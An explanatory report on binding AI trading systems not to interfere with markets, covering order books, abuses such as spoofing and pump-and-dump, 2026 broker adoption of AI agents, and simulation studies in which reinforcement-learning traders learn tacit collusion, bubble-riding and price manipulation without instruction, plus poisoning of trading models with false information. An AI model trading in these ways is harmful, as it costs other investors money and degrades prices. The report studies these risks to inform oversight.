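# Binding AI systems not to interfere with financial markets: whether to do it and how to enforce it

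## Background: how orders move prices and what counts as interference

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now place orders in real brokerage accounts, advise investors and help to produce the news on which other people trade. Some are AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a connection to a broker. The companies that build these systems, the people who use them and the authorities that supervise markets face the question of whether to bind them to a commitment not to interfere with markets, and how to enforce it. Interference here means moving prices, or influencing the decisions of companies, by means other than honest trading on information one may lawfully use. A commitment is a promise that limits future conduct and that someone can check and enforce. What a commitment against interference could sensibly require depends on how a market turns orders into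 prices.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A trader who wants to set a price places a limit order, for instance to buy 250 shares at no more than $10.00, and the order waits in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which trades against the best waiting orders on the other side. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price a waiting seller will accept is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. When a trading app shows a single price, it is usually the price of the last trade or the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask.

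Suppose the book for a small company's shares looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.10 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.05 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 250 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 400 |

The midpoint is $10.01. An investor now sends a market order to buy 500 shares. It takes all 200 shares at $10.02 and then all 300 at $10.05, for a total of $5,019, or just under $10.04 a share. The best ask is now $10.10 and the best bid is still $10.00, so the midpoint has risen by four cents, about 0.4%, to $10.05. The investor has paid $9 more than 500 shares would have cost at the original best ask of $10.02.

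That rise is the order's price impact. A smaller order also has some impact, though it is harder to see. Buying 100 shares leaves the best ask at $10.02 but halves the number of shares waiting there, so the next buyer reaches $10.05 sooner. Sellers also tend to raise their prices a little after a purchase, because the buyer may know something they don't. Even an order that never trades can affect the price, because other traders may take a large waiting buy order as a sign of demand.

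Part of the impact usually fades as new sellers fill the gap, and part of it stays. To limit their impact, large investors split big orders into small pieces and spread them over hours or days. A common rule of thumb is that a large order moves the price by a fraction of roughly σ√(Q/V), where σ is the share's typical daily movement, Q is the size of the order and V is the number of shares that trade in a day. If a share typically moves 2% in a day, an order worth 1% of the day's volume would shift the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large would shift it by about twice as much.

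The same reasoning extends to a whole market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) writes the next price as P(t+1) = F(P(t), Q(t), X(t)), where P(t) is the current price, Q(t) is the sum of all participants' actions, each weighted by the participant's trading capacity, and X(t) stands for market conditions and news. Gong offers this as a sketch and has not fitted it to data. Because Q(t) is a sum, a thousand AI agents that each buy a negligible amount at the same moment affect the market as one large order would, an effect that the example with one investor cannot show.

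### The abuses

Market abuse is the legal category that covers manipulation and insider dealing. The tests for it vary by country, but the conduct is fairly easy to describe.

Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply or demand. Suppose the 300 shares on offer at $10.05 in the book above belong to one trader, who now adds a buy order for 5,000 shares at $9.99. The buy orders for 250 shares at $10.00 would be filled first, so the new order will probably not trade at once. Other people see it, expect the price to rise and buy what is on offer, including the trader's 300 shares. The trader then cancels the order for 5,000. The buyers have paid more than they would have if they had known the real demand.

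A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. It can happen by accident, when orders from two strategies in one account match in the order book. A trader who does it on purpose creates trading volume without any change of ownership, and others who mistake that volume for real interest buy or sell on a false signal.

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys a cheap, thinly traded share, promotes it until other buyers push up the price, and sells to them near the top. The price then falls, leaving late buyers with shares worth far less than they paid. The promotion often involves lies, but it need not. Spreading false information is an abuse even if the person spreading it never trades. Someone who forges a press release or invents a rumour about a bank's losses can move a price and also lead the company's lenders and customers to act on false information.

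Insider dealing is trading on non-public information that the trader has no right to use, such as a planned merger that a banker learned of while advising the buyer. Whoever sells to the insider gives up a gain that they would have kept if they had known the same information. If outsiders expect to trade with insiders often, they will trade less or ask for a wider spread.

Collusion is an understanding among traders not to compete. If the firms that quote prices in a share all keep the spread at ten cents when competition would reduce it to two, each trade with them costs the buyer or seller an extra four cents a share. Traders can reach the same result through tacit collusion, in which they hold back from competing without agreeing to or communicating with each other. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading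 agents could engage in collusive behaviour (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### Why "do not affect the market" cannot be the rule

The investor who bought 500 shares moved the price by four cents. That investor might be a pension fund whose analysts had read the company's accounts and thought the shares cheap. The purchase is not abusive, though a spoofer might well move the price by less. An AI forbidden to move prices could not trade at all. Price impact is also useful, because people who have studied a company buy when its shares look cheap, and their buying pushes the price towards what the company is worth.

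A cap on how far an AI agent may move a price might limit damage, but it would not distinguish honest trading from dishonest trading. Under a cap of 0.1%, for example, a fund that has to sell a large holding to pay its pensioners would break the rule, while a spoofer who takes a fraction of a cent at a time would comply.

Trading activity often does not show whether a trader is interfering with the market. Market makers, the firms that keep both buy and sell orders in the book and profit from the spread, legitimately cancel many orders because they must update their quotes when prices change. A single cancelled order from a spoofer looks the same. The difference is what the trader intended when placing the order, which an observer has to infer from a pattern across many orders. In insider dealing, the order also looks ordinary and may even push the price towards its correct level. The wrong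 lies entirely in where the trader's information came from, which the order book does not record.

A commitment can therefore take two broad forms. Abstention means not trading at all, or not trading certain instruments. It is comparatively easy to check, but it rules out every honest use along with the dishonest ones. A conduct restraint allows trading but prohibits named abuses, so enforcers must be able to distinguish a spoof from an order cancelled after a change of mind. With a human trader, investigators can look for intent in messages and testimony. It is unclear whether an AI model "means" to cancel an order in the same sense, and this causes much of the difficulty in writing and enforcing a conduct restraint.

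### The parties

The developer is the company that trains an AI model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The user is the person or firm that uses an AI agent in a market. The broker holds the user's account and passes orders to the exchange, which runs the order book. The regulator writes and enforces the rules. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

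Brokers, exchanges and AI developers each see different parts of trading activity. A broker sees every order from an account it holds, but not what the same person does through a different broker. An exchange sees everything in its own book, but not the instructions that a user typed to an agent. Developers receive requests from thousands of unconnected users on their servers. The April 2026 CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* argued that AI companies are for this reason the only parties who can see how many trading agents run on their models. This is true of models that the developer hosts, but not of models that users download and run on their own machines.

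Responsibility currently falls mostly on the people closest to the trade. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that responsibility for the way an agent is built, and for whatever it then does, lies with the customer alone. The Paypers reported in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* that the FCA similarly holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. The FCA also warned technology companies that the label "technology provider" does not exempt them from needing authorisation if their agents do regulated work, such as giving financial advice. The responsibility of a developer that only supplies the underlying model is less settled.

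### Three kinds of trading system

"AI trading" refers to very different kinds of systems, and people talk past one another when they do not say which kind they mean. Gong sorts these systems into three generations.

Fixed-rule algorithms, the first kind used in trading, follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as splitting an order into fifty pieces or selling if the price falls below a given level. They made electronic trading faster and cheaper, but they do not interpret news or revise their aims. If one of them spoofs, it is most likely because a person programmed it to.

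Learning algorithms find patterns in data instead. Firms have used them to forecast returns and volatility, score credit and detect fraud. According to Gong, the system typically produced a forecast or a score, and people decided what to do with it. Some learning systems also choose the trades. A developer can train one by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earned the most reward. Such a system may find an abusive strategy without anyone programming it in, if the strategy earns reward and nothing in the training penalises it.

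Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary language. They can read company filings and news, plan a series of steps, use other software and, where the user permits it, send orders. Gong argues that all the work from gathering information to acting on it can now be automated, whereas earlier systems automated only one part. These agents are attractive for a commitment not to interfere because a user or developer can tell them in plain words not to manipulate the market, but they may not interpret those words as intended.

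Firms can combine these. For example, an agent may use a learned forecast to pick a trade, then pass the order to a fixed-rule program to execute. Gong expects that in the near term agents will mostly work under "bounded autonomy", as supervised assistants or as execution tools within limits that people set.

### How far AI trading had come by late 2026

Automated trading is old and widespread. The CNA commentary cites an estimate that algorithms account for 70 to 80 per cent of trading in the spot foreign-exchange market. In 2026, ordinary investors became able to hand their accounts to a language model.

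Brokers began connecting AI agents to their platforms around February 2026, according to Adoni. ThinkMarkets, a broker licensed in several countries, released a plug-in in June that lets models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT operate a customer's account. Robinhood, the American retail broker, launched accounts for AI agents in July. IG Group and eToro have also offered connections, as have MetaQuotes and Spotware, whose software most retail currency brokers use. Many of these links use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms that had enabled it, nine of which allowed Claude. Many accounts may therefore end up relying on the same model, which could lead to herding, where many traders make the same trade at the same time because they use the same signals or models.

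There is little data on actual use. Within a month, Robinhood's agent accounts drew interest from at least 50,000 people, or about 0.4% of its some 14 million active users, but this figure does not measure how many of them let an agent place an order. ThinkMarkets' chief executive, Nauman Anees, told Adoni that most customers used the plug-in for analysis and research, though the trading volume it generated had started to rise.

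Some people build their own trading agents instead of using a broker's plug-in. The CNA commentator, a hydrologist who had never traded, described building an autonomous system in six days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It reads news and social media, estimates probabilities and trades around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events. He also cited reports that bots held 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, and that AI agents ran more than 30% of its wallets. Those figures are second-hand, and "bot" can mean a fixed-rule program as well as a language model. His own case is better evidence for a narrower claim, that building a trading agent no longer takes a team or any background in finance.

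These agents do not necessarily trade well. Several public contests have given language models real money, and a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor carried in May 2026 collected the results. In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 had eight leading models trade American technology shares for two weeks. It ran four competitions, each with a different instruction: trade on a range of signals, play defensively, take account of rivals' performance, or use high leverage (borrowed money). Each model received $10,000 per competition, for a total of $320,000 across all models and competitions. The models lost about a third of the total, and only six of the 32 results were profits.

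The models also traded differently from one another. In the competition where models were told how their rivals were doing, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best result of the whole contest with 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen took large risks with borrowed money. This is some evidence against the fear that all language models will trade alike, but the contest did not test the more worrying case, in which thousands of users run the same model.

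Models did similarly in other trading arenas. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 arenas like Alpha Arena and found that the median model made money in only two, though every arena had at least one winner. Moran thought most of the experiments were too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, and noted that the models lacked a hedge fund's proprietary research and fast execution. Most professionally managed funds also trail the market. The results date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have appeared since. Public results may also leave out successful strategies. The data scientist Alexander Izydorczyk wrote that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while." Even agents with poor returns can interfere with markets, because an agent that loses money still moves prices, and one that trades 1,418 times in two weeks does so often.

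Large institutions have moved more slowly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April (Bruce, 2026, for Reuters), records the Committee's conclusion that participants in the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would present systemic risk, meaning a risk to the system as a whole. The Committee said the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to deploy more AI, and it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

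The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave some of the detail behind that judgement. Trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and very little for fully autonomous trading. They found the systems' outputs hard to predict, and the systems themselves hard to test and limit in markets where economic relationships keep changing. The Bank thought firms might rely on these systems more directly if they began to beat older models in tests. To study what would happen then, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers.

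A survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October is consistent with this. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so many of these agents have nothing to do with trading, and the results describe only the firms that took part.

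The hydrologist argued in his commentary that the Committee was looking at regulated firms when it made its April judgement, while people building agents at home have no compliance departments and no duty to report anything. He is right that a survey of banks will miss these people. His objection is weaker for shares than for prediction markets, because a private investor's share orders normally pass through a regulated broker that could count the accounts under an agent's control. There is also no evidence yet that such accounts trade enough to threaten a major market. The concern is what many of them might do together, so their combined size matters more than the size of any one account.

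By November the Committee had changed its emphasis more than its view. Business Quarter reported that it still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but that it wanted safeguards to keep pace with the authority firms give agents, and that it noted agents could strain markets even when each one worked as intended. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents.

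## What trading algorithms learn to do when nothing restrains them

Rules aimed at people who mean to cheat will miss part of the danger if a trading system rewarded only for making money can learn market abuse by itself. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulated markets where reinforcement learning algorithms do the trading. In some of these markets the algorithms learned to hold back from competing with one another, and in others they pushed an asset's price above its value and profited from the rise and fall. Live markets have provided almost no evidence either way, and economists disagree about how far the simulations apply to them.

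### How Q-learning works

The experiments on collusion use Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every state it can observe, such as a combination of recent prices, and a column for every action open to it, such as buying six units. Each entry is a Q-value, a running estimate of what that action is worth in that state, counting both the profit it brings now and the profits it leads to later. (This Q has nothing to do with the order size Q in the rule of thumb for price impact.)

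After each trade the algorithm revises the one entry it has just tried:

Q_new(s, x) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q_old(s′, x′)]

Here s is the state the algorithm was in, x is the action it took and π is the profit it earned. The market then moves to a new state, s′, and max Q_old(s′, x′) is the highest entry in that state's row, the best the algorithm currently expects to do from there. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's profit relative to today's. The forgetting rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new result relative to what the table held before.

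Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and the old entry is 100. The algorithm trades, earns 8 and moves to a state whose best entry is 110. The new estimate is 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5, so the entry becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 112.5 = 101.25. Every other entry stays the same. If the algorithm stops choosing an action, the entry for that action therefore keeps its last value, even if that value is wrong.

The algorithm either exploits what it has learned, by taking the action with the highest entry in the current row, or explores, by taking an action at random. It explores less as training goes on. In the main experiment described below, the chance of a random action starts at 100% and drops under 1% once the algorithm has encountered the same asset value about ten million times. The algorithm needs no theory of markets, and it has no information about who else is trading or how its profit came about.

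### Two speculators and a market maker

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning algorithms act as professional speculators. The market is based on a standard 1985 model by Albert Kyle. In each period, a new asset appears, trades once and pays out its value. Two speculators know this value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below its usual level and less when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price. A speculator who buys x units of an asset worth v at price p earns (v − p)x.

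Each speculator's purchases raise the price that both pay. In a simplified example without noise, the price starts at $100, each unit bought raises it by $1, and both speculators know that this period's asset is worth $124.

| What the two speculators buy | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 (competition) | $116 | $64 and $64 |
| 6 and 6 (cartel) | $112 | $72 and $72 |
| 9 and 6 (one breaks ranks) | $115 | $81 and $54 |

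The first row is the competitive benchmark. If one speculator buys eight units, the other can do no better than buy eight too. The second row is the cartel benchmark, the most the two can earn if they coordinate. Both make more money by buying less. The price is also further from the asset's true value, at $112 instead of $116, so anyone who relies on the price for information is worse off.

Dou and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the first benchmark towards the second. When the market had little noise, the algorithms got about 75% of the way, and their profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level. These two figures are consistent with the example, where three quarters of the way from $64 to $72 is $70, about 9% more than $64. A gain of that size would matter a great deal to a trading firm, though it is much smaller than the doubling of prices that people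 may associate with a cartel.

No one told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages. Goldstein told Rogelberg that nothing in the code refers to collusion (*‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, 2025). The algorithms came to trade with restraint in two ways, depending on how noisy the market was.

### Punishment when the market is quiet

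The cartel row of the table is hard to sustain, because either speculator could make $81 instead of $72 by buying nine units. Economists usually explain such restraint by the threat of losing future profits. Take rounder numbers. A trader earns 10 in each period while both hold back, 14 in the one period when it breaks ranks, and 6 in every period after that, because the other trader has gone back to full competition. Holding back for ever is worth 10 + 10ρ + 10ρ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − ρ). Breaking ranks is worth 14 + 6ρ/(1 − ρ). Holding back is at least as good if

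10/(1 − ρ) ≥ 14 + 6ρ/(1 − ρ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − ρ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8ρ, so ρ must be at least 0.5. A trader who values next period's profit at least half as much as today's has no reason to deviate. The same calculation for the table above gives a threshold of (81 − 72)/(81 − 64), or about 0.53. Dou and colleagues set ρ at 0.95 to represent high-frequency trading, where the next period is only moments away, so their speculators stood to lose a lot by deviating.

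This calculation assumes that the other trader notices every breach and punishes it forever. In a market, speculators can't see each other's orders, only the price, which noise traders also move. Economists have known since the 1980s that traders can use a price trigger instead of observing each other directly. They hold back as long as the price stays within the range that restraint would produce, and compete hard for a while after it leaves that range. Random noise will sometimes trigger this punishment even when neither trader has stopped holding back. If there is too much noise, traders can infer too little from the price about each other's actions, and the scheme collapses.

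Dou and colleagues proved that the scheme also needs a large group of investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders. Speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid giving their information away, and the price again reveals too little about their conduct.

The algorithms learn this behavior by trial and error, without such reasoning. Early in training, each algorithm faces an opponent that acts at random, and large orders earn good profits against it. As random actions become rarer, both algorithms place large orders, prices move sharply, and the profit from large orders falls. Through occasional exploration, they then learn that smaller orders earn more after moderate price moves. Once both place smaller orders in those conditions, price moves stay moderate and the small orders continue. After a sharp move,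 large orders are still more profitable, so both algorithms return to them for a while. This return to competition works as a punishment, although neither algorithm has a concept of punishment.

Two tests support this account. In the first, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to 1,000 simulations in which training had finished, moving the price against the speculators. When the extra order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the algorithms did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount in each case, and reacted more weakly in the period after that. A price trigger would produce this kind of threshold. In the second test, the researchers removed the previous period's price from what the algorithms could observe, and the extra profit disappeared. Giving the algorithms a longer history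 of prices and orders strengthened the collusion.

The second test is more convincing because it changes only one thing and the profit disappears. It also suggests that this form of collusion could grow as trading systems gain memory. Dou and colleagues say the result only approximates the textbook equilibrium, in the sense that their numerical tests found no small change of strategy that would increase profit.

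### Learning bias when the market is noisy

In a second set of experiments, the noise orders were typically a thousand times larger. Price triggers cannot work with that much noise, and the algorithms did not learn them. They still earned more than they would have under competition, and their extra profit grew as noise rose further.

The cause is a flaw in how the algorithms learn. Suppose an aggressive order earns 8 on average, a cautious one earns 7, and the algorithm's table records both values correctly. One day noise traders buy at the same time as the algorithm, and the aggressive order loses 20. If we ignore future profits and set α to 0.1, its entry drops to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. The cautious order now looks better, so the algorithm switches to it, and the aggressive order's entry stays at 5.2 until random exploration leads the algorithm to try it again.

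If the noise had gone the other way and the aggressive order had earned 36, its entry would have risen to 10.8. The algorithm would then have kept placing aggressive orders, and their ordinary results would have pulled the entry back towards 8. Bad luck isn't corrected in this way, because the algorithm stops placing the orders that would correct it. Aggressive orders are more exposed to noise, so they are the ones the algorithm wrongly gives up. When every speculator's algorithm makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

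The discount factor ρ strongly affects collusion by price trigger but hardly affects the learning bias, as one would expect if the bias involves no threat about the future. More noise weakens the collusion and strengthens the bias, so the extra profit is lowest at intermediate noise levels. Adding more speculators reduces both. Both mechanisms do much the same harm, making the market less liquid and prices less informative.

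The bias seems to occur in other markets too. Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute discussed the paper at a workshop, and his slides, also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Yang, 2025), listed other simulations in which Q-learning algorithms preferred safe choices. In one, market makers did not undercut one another's prices. In another, from Yang's own work, speculators attacked a currency less often and so avoided setting off crises. The caution that weakens competition may therefore stabilize a market in other circumstances.

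It is debatable whether the learning bias counts as collusion. An algorithm in this state could earn more by trading more aggressively but has not learned this, so its restraint does not depend on a threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers would have reserved the word for strategies that involve punishment. They instead define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level combined with an option to gain by deviating at the others' expense.

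Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejected the label "collusion" for both mechanisms, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. This objection is more to the word than to the finding, since the profits and the poorer prices are the same under any name. It does point to a practical difficulty apart from legal intent, because a speculator who buys six units when nine would pay better has placed an honest order that no list of forbidden trades would include. Detecting the pattern requires comparing the price with the one competition would have produced, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

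### Pushing a price past its value

The algorithms in the experiments so far profited by doing less, and a second paper by the same three economists examines whether algorithms can also learn to profit by doing more. The algorithms in the first paper only react to past outcomes, but developers can add structure that lets an algorithm anticipate how its trades will change the market and plan several steps ahead, as Goldstein explained to the European Central Bank in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. This is called AI planning or coupled Q-learning.

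*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the market in which such algorithms trade as having a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited capacity. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. The speculators buy heavily together, trend followers see the rise and join in, and the price reaches $110. The speculators then sell to the latecomers, and the price returns to $104. The speculators have earned more than the news was worth, at the trend followers' expense. The scheme works in reverse with bad news.

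Dou gives two reasons why this kind of coordination is harder to sustain than simple restraint. First, once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so no one wants to keep to the plan that suited everyone at the start. Second, if one speculator fails to join in the buying and no large bubble forms, the others have little to withhold as punishment.

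The planning algorithms still coordinated without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price trigger. Where trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and exploited them. Goldstein reported that the resulting price path differed from those produced by competitive trading and by the simpler, reactive algorithms. The ability to plan therefore seems to have caused this difference, which is worrying because developers of AI agents are trying to improve planning.

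This result is closer than the first to an abuse that regulators would recognise. It resembles a pump-and-dump, except that the speculators spread no false information and every order is real. It requires many trend followers, though herding AI agents might fill that role instead of humans. It also requires arbitrageurs to be too constrained to sell the share back down to $104 as soon as it rises above that price. Large, heavily traded shares usually attract plenty of traders ready to do this, but thinly traded ones may not.

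### Finding a manipulation from limited data

The algorithms in these two papers could train for as long as the researchers liked, but a real trader has limited data, and every experiment costs money. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) asked whether a learning algorithm can find a profitable manipulation under those conditions, and whether it does so better than a trader using a mathematical model.

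Researchers built a market in which manipulation is profitable. A single trader starts and ends with no shares and has 21 steps in between, so any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price. An order for v shares moves the price permanently by θ × v^δ, where θ sets the scale and δ is 0.1. Because δ is so small, one large order moves the price much less than many small orders for the same total number of shares. Buying one share in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20θ, while selling all 20 at once lowers it by only about 1.35θ. The trader can therefore push the price up gradually and sell near the top. Trading quickly has a separate cost, but the strategy makes money as long as the orders are small enough to keep that cost below the gain.

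The learning algorithm received 500 practice rounds. It observed the time, its holdings and the price, but not how orders moved prices. The rival method started with the correct formula, a great advantage, but had to estimate the numbers in that formula from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before calculating the best strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the resulting strategies on 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility (the size of random price movements). The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

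| Volatility | Learning, 500 rounds | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The formula did poorly because of estimation error. At the middle level of volatility, 500 orders gave an average estimate for δ of 0.79, when the true value was 0.1, so the resulting strategy was designed for a different market. The learning algorithm skips the estimate and adjusts its trades directly to the profits they bring. With equal data, it did better than the formula at every level of volatility. When the formula had ten times as much data, it did better than the learning algorithm at the lowest volatility but still did worse at the middle one.

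At the highest volatility, however, the learning algorithm's average profit of 11 was too small relative to the random swings to distinguish from zero, and the same was true even of a strategy calculated with perfect knowledge of the market. Tsaknaki and colleagues had derived this volatility level from price data for Microsoft shares in April 2018. The two levels at which the algorithm reliably made a profit were about one-sixth and one-eighth as high. Someone who could repeat the trade many thousands of times might still profit in the noisier market, but the noise makes the opportunity very hard to find or confirm.

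The reward formula is another reason not to read too much into the word "discover". In the main experiment it gave the algorithm credit for buying, and Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the algorithm's habit of buying first is consistent with this. When they reversed the sign, the algorithm sold first. Both approaches are profitable in this market. They also state that reinforcement learning does not create manipulation where the market offers no opportunity for it. Their study adds that where an opportunity exists, a trader can exploit it without understanding it.

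Earlier simulations of learned manipulation vary in how much of the manipulation the researchers built in. In some work on spoofing, they included the deceptive order among the algorithm's possible actions, and the algorithm learned only when to use it. In another simulation, a search procedure arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern by trading against trend followers. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained what they call a manipulator on cryptocurrency prices. They created it by adding a reward for frequent trading, and its orders could not move prices. Their study may help to describe how such a trader behaves, but it is not evidence that an algorithm rewarded only for profit would become one.

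### Whether the simulations carry over to real markets

In his paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein called the results of simulated trading by algorithms "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. He argued that experiments with human volunteers raise the worry that people behave differently in a laboratory than in ordinary life, but that this worry is "unlikely to arise" with algorithms, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a simulation or a real market. In the accompanying slides, he more cautiously called AI experiments "less subject" to such concerns (Goldstein 2026).

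He is right that a Q-learning algorithm will not behave well merely because a researcher is watching. But a laboratory can also mislead because its conditions differ from those outside, even if the algorithm is unaware of the difference. In his own results, changing the noise or the mix of investors changes which kind of collusion appears, and hiding a single past price eliminates one kind.

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. In the main experiment of the first paper, two speculators both know exactly what the asset is worth, and they learn at the end of every period whether they were right. The rules never change. The algorithm distinguishes only 31 prices and ten asset values, and it chooses among 15 order sizes. In a real market, dozens of firms may hold different and partly mistaken views of the same share, and newcomers can enter whenever profits look good. Dou and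 colleagues found that collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows, so using only two makes collusion more likely. But a few firms dominate some kinds of fast trading, and more capable algorithms might learn more than these simple ones did.

Training time is another obstacle. The researchers counted a simulation as finished once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, that is between about 231 days and nearly 1,600 years. Yang doubted that trading firms would train algorithms for so long, that market conditions would stay stable meanwhile, or that there would be enough observations to learn from.

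Dou and colleagues answer the first of these doubts by saying that hedge funds often train their algorithms in simulated markets before letting them trade, because learning in a real market is slow and expensive. Their own simulations took up to six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores, which is within the reach of any large fund. But the two algorithms in their experiments learned by trading against each other, and each one's restraint developed in response to the other's. Rival firms train their algorithms separately, in simulators of their own design. It is uncertain whether algorithms that first meet in a live market would recognise each other's price triggers or simply compete. Each algorithm can acquire the learning bias alone, so that bias may be more likely than the price-trigger strategy to survive the move to a real market.

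Market data cannot currently settle the matter. Goldstein himself says that no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms, and Aldridge and colleagues similarly note that public records do not label traders by type. A researcher who found unusually cautious trading in some market could not tell whether algorithms were responsible. The first paper, by Dou and colleagues, had also not completed peer review at last report. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it.

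Reinforcement learning is nonetheless already used outside the laboratory. Dou and colleagues note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. The approval is evidence of adoption, not abuse, and the Bank of England found in 2026 that trading firms still made very little use of fully autonomous systems. Goldstein, discussing an earlier version of the first paper with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, called collusion one potential adverse effect and said it would take broader research to judge whether AI helps or harms prices overall. None of these experiments tested the language-model agents that brokers now connect to customers' accounts, which need different tests.

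## How an AI can move prices and companies without trading for itself

The simulated traders that learned to collude or to inflate a bubble did so with their own orders, so a rule against AI systems trading would have stopped them. AI systems could still influence prices and companies in other ways. An AI can write a false report that other traders act on, or give thousands of investors the same advice. An AI's release can change what investors think other companies are worth, and an AI can help shareholders and directors decide what a company does. Only some of this influence is interference, and much of it is useful.

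### False information

Many trading systems now process news and social media directly, so a false report can move a price before any person has seen it. The Dutch markets authority (AFM) says in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that an attacker can plant misleading material in a model's training data or feed false signals to a model already in use. The AFM's statement *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) adds that a single fake report "could theoretically" set off hundreds of algorithms within seconds, without anyone placing a misleading order.

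A trading system may act on a report it has not verified because checking takes time and the price moves in the meantime. Suppose a system gives a rumour a 40% chance of being true. If the rumour is true, the index will rise by 8%, and if it is false, the system will lose 2% getting out. Buying at once has an expected gain of 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2, or 2%. A system that waits for confirmation pays the higher price and gains nothing. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, said more generally at a conference session that algorithms make it cheaper to trade fast on imprecise information, and that this reduces the reward for trading slowly on better information (Atlanta Fed transcript, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026).

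In April 2025, a rumour on X moved the American stock market sharply. An account with just over 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to the AFM, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, a rise of about 8.5% from its low. The market gained and then lost trillions of dollars in value before the White House denied the rumour.

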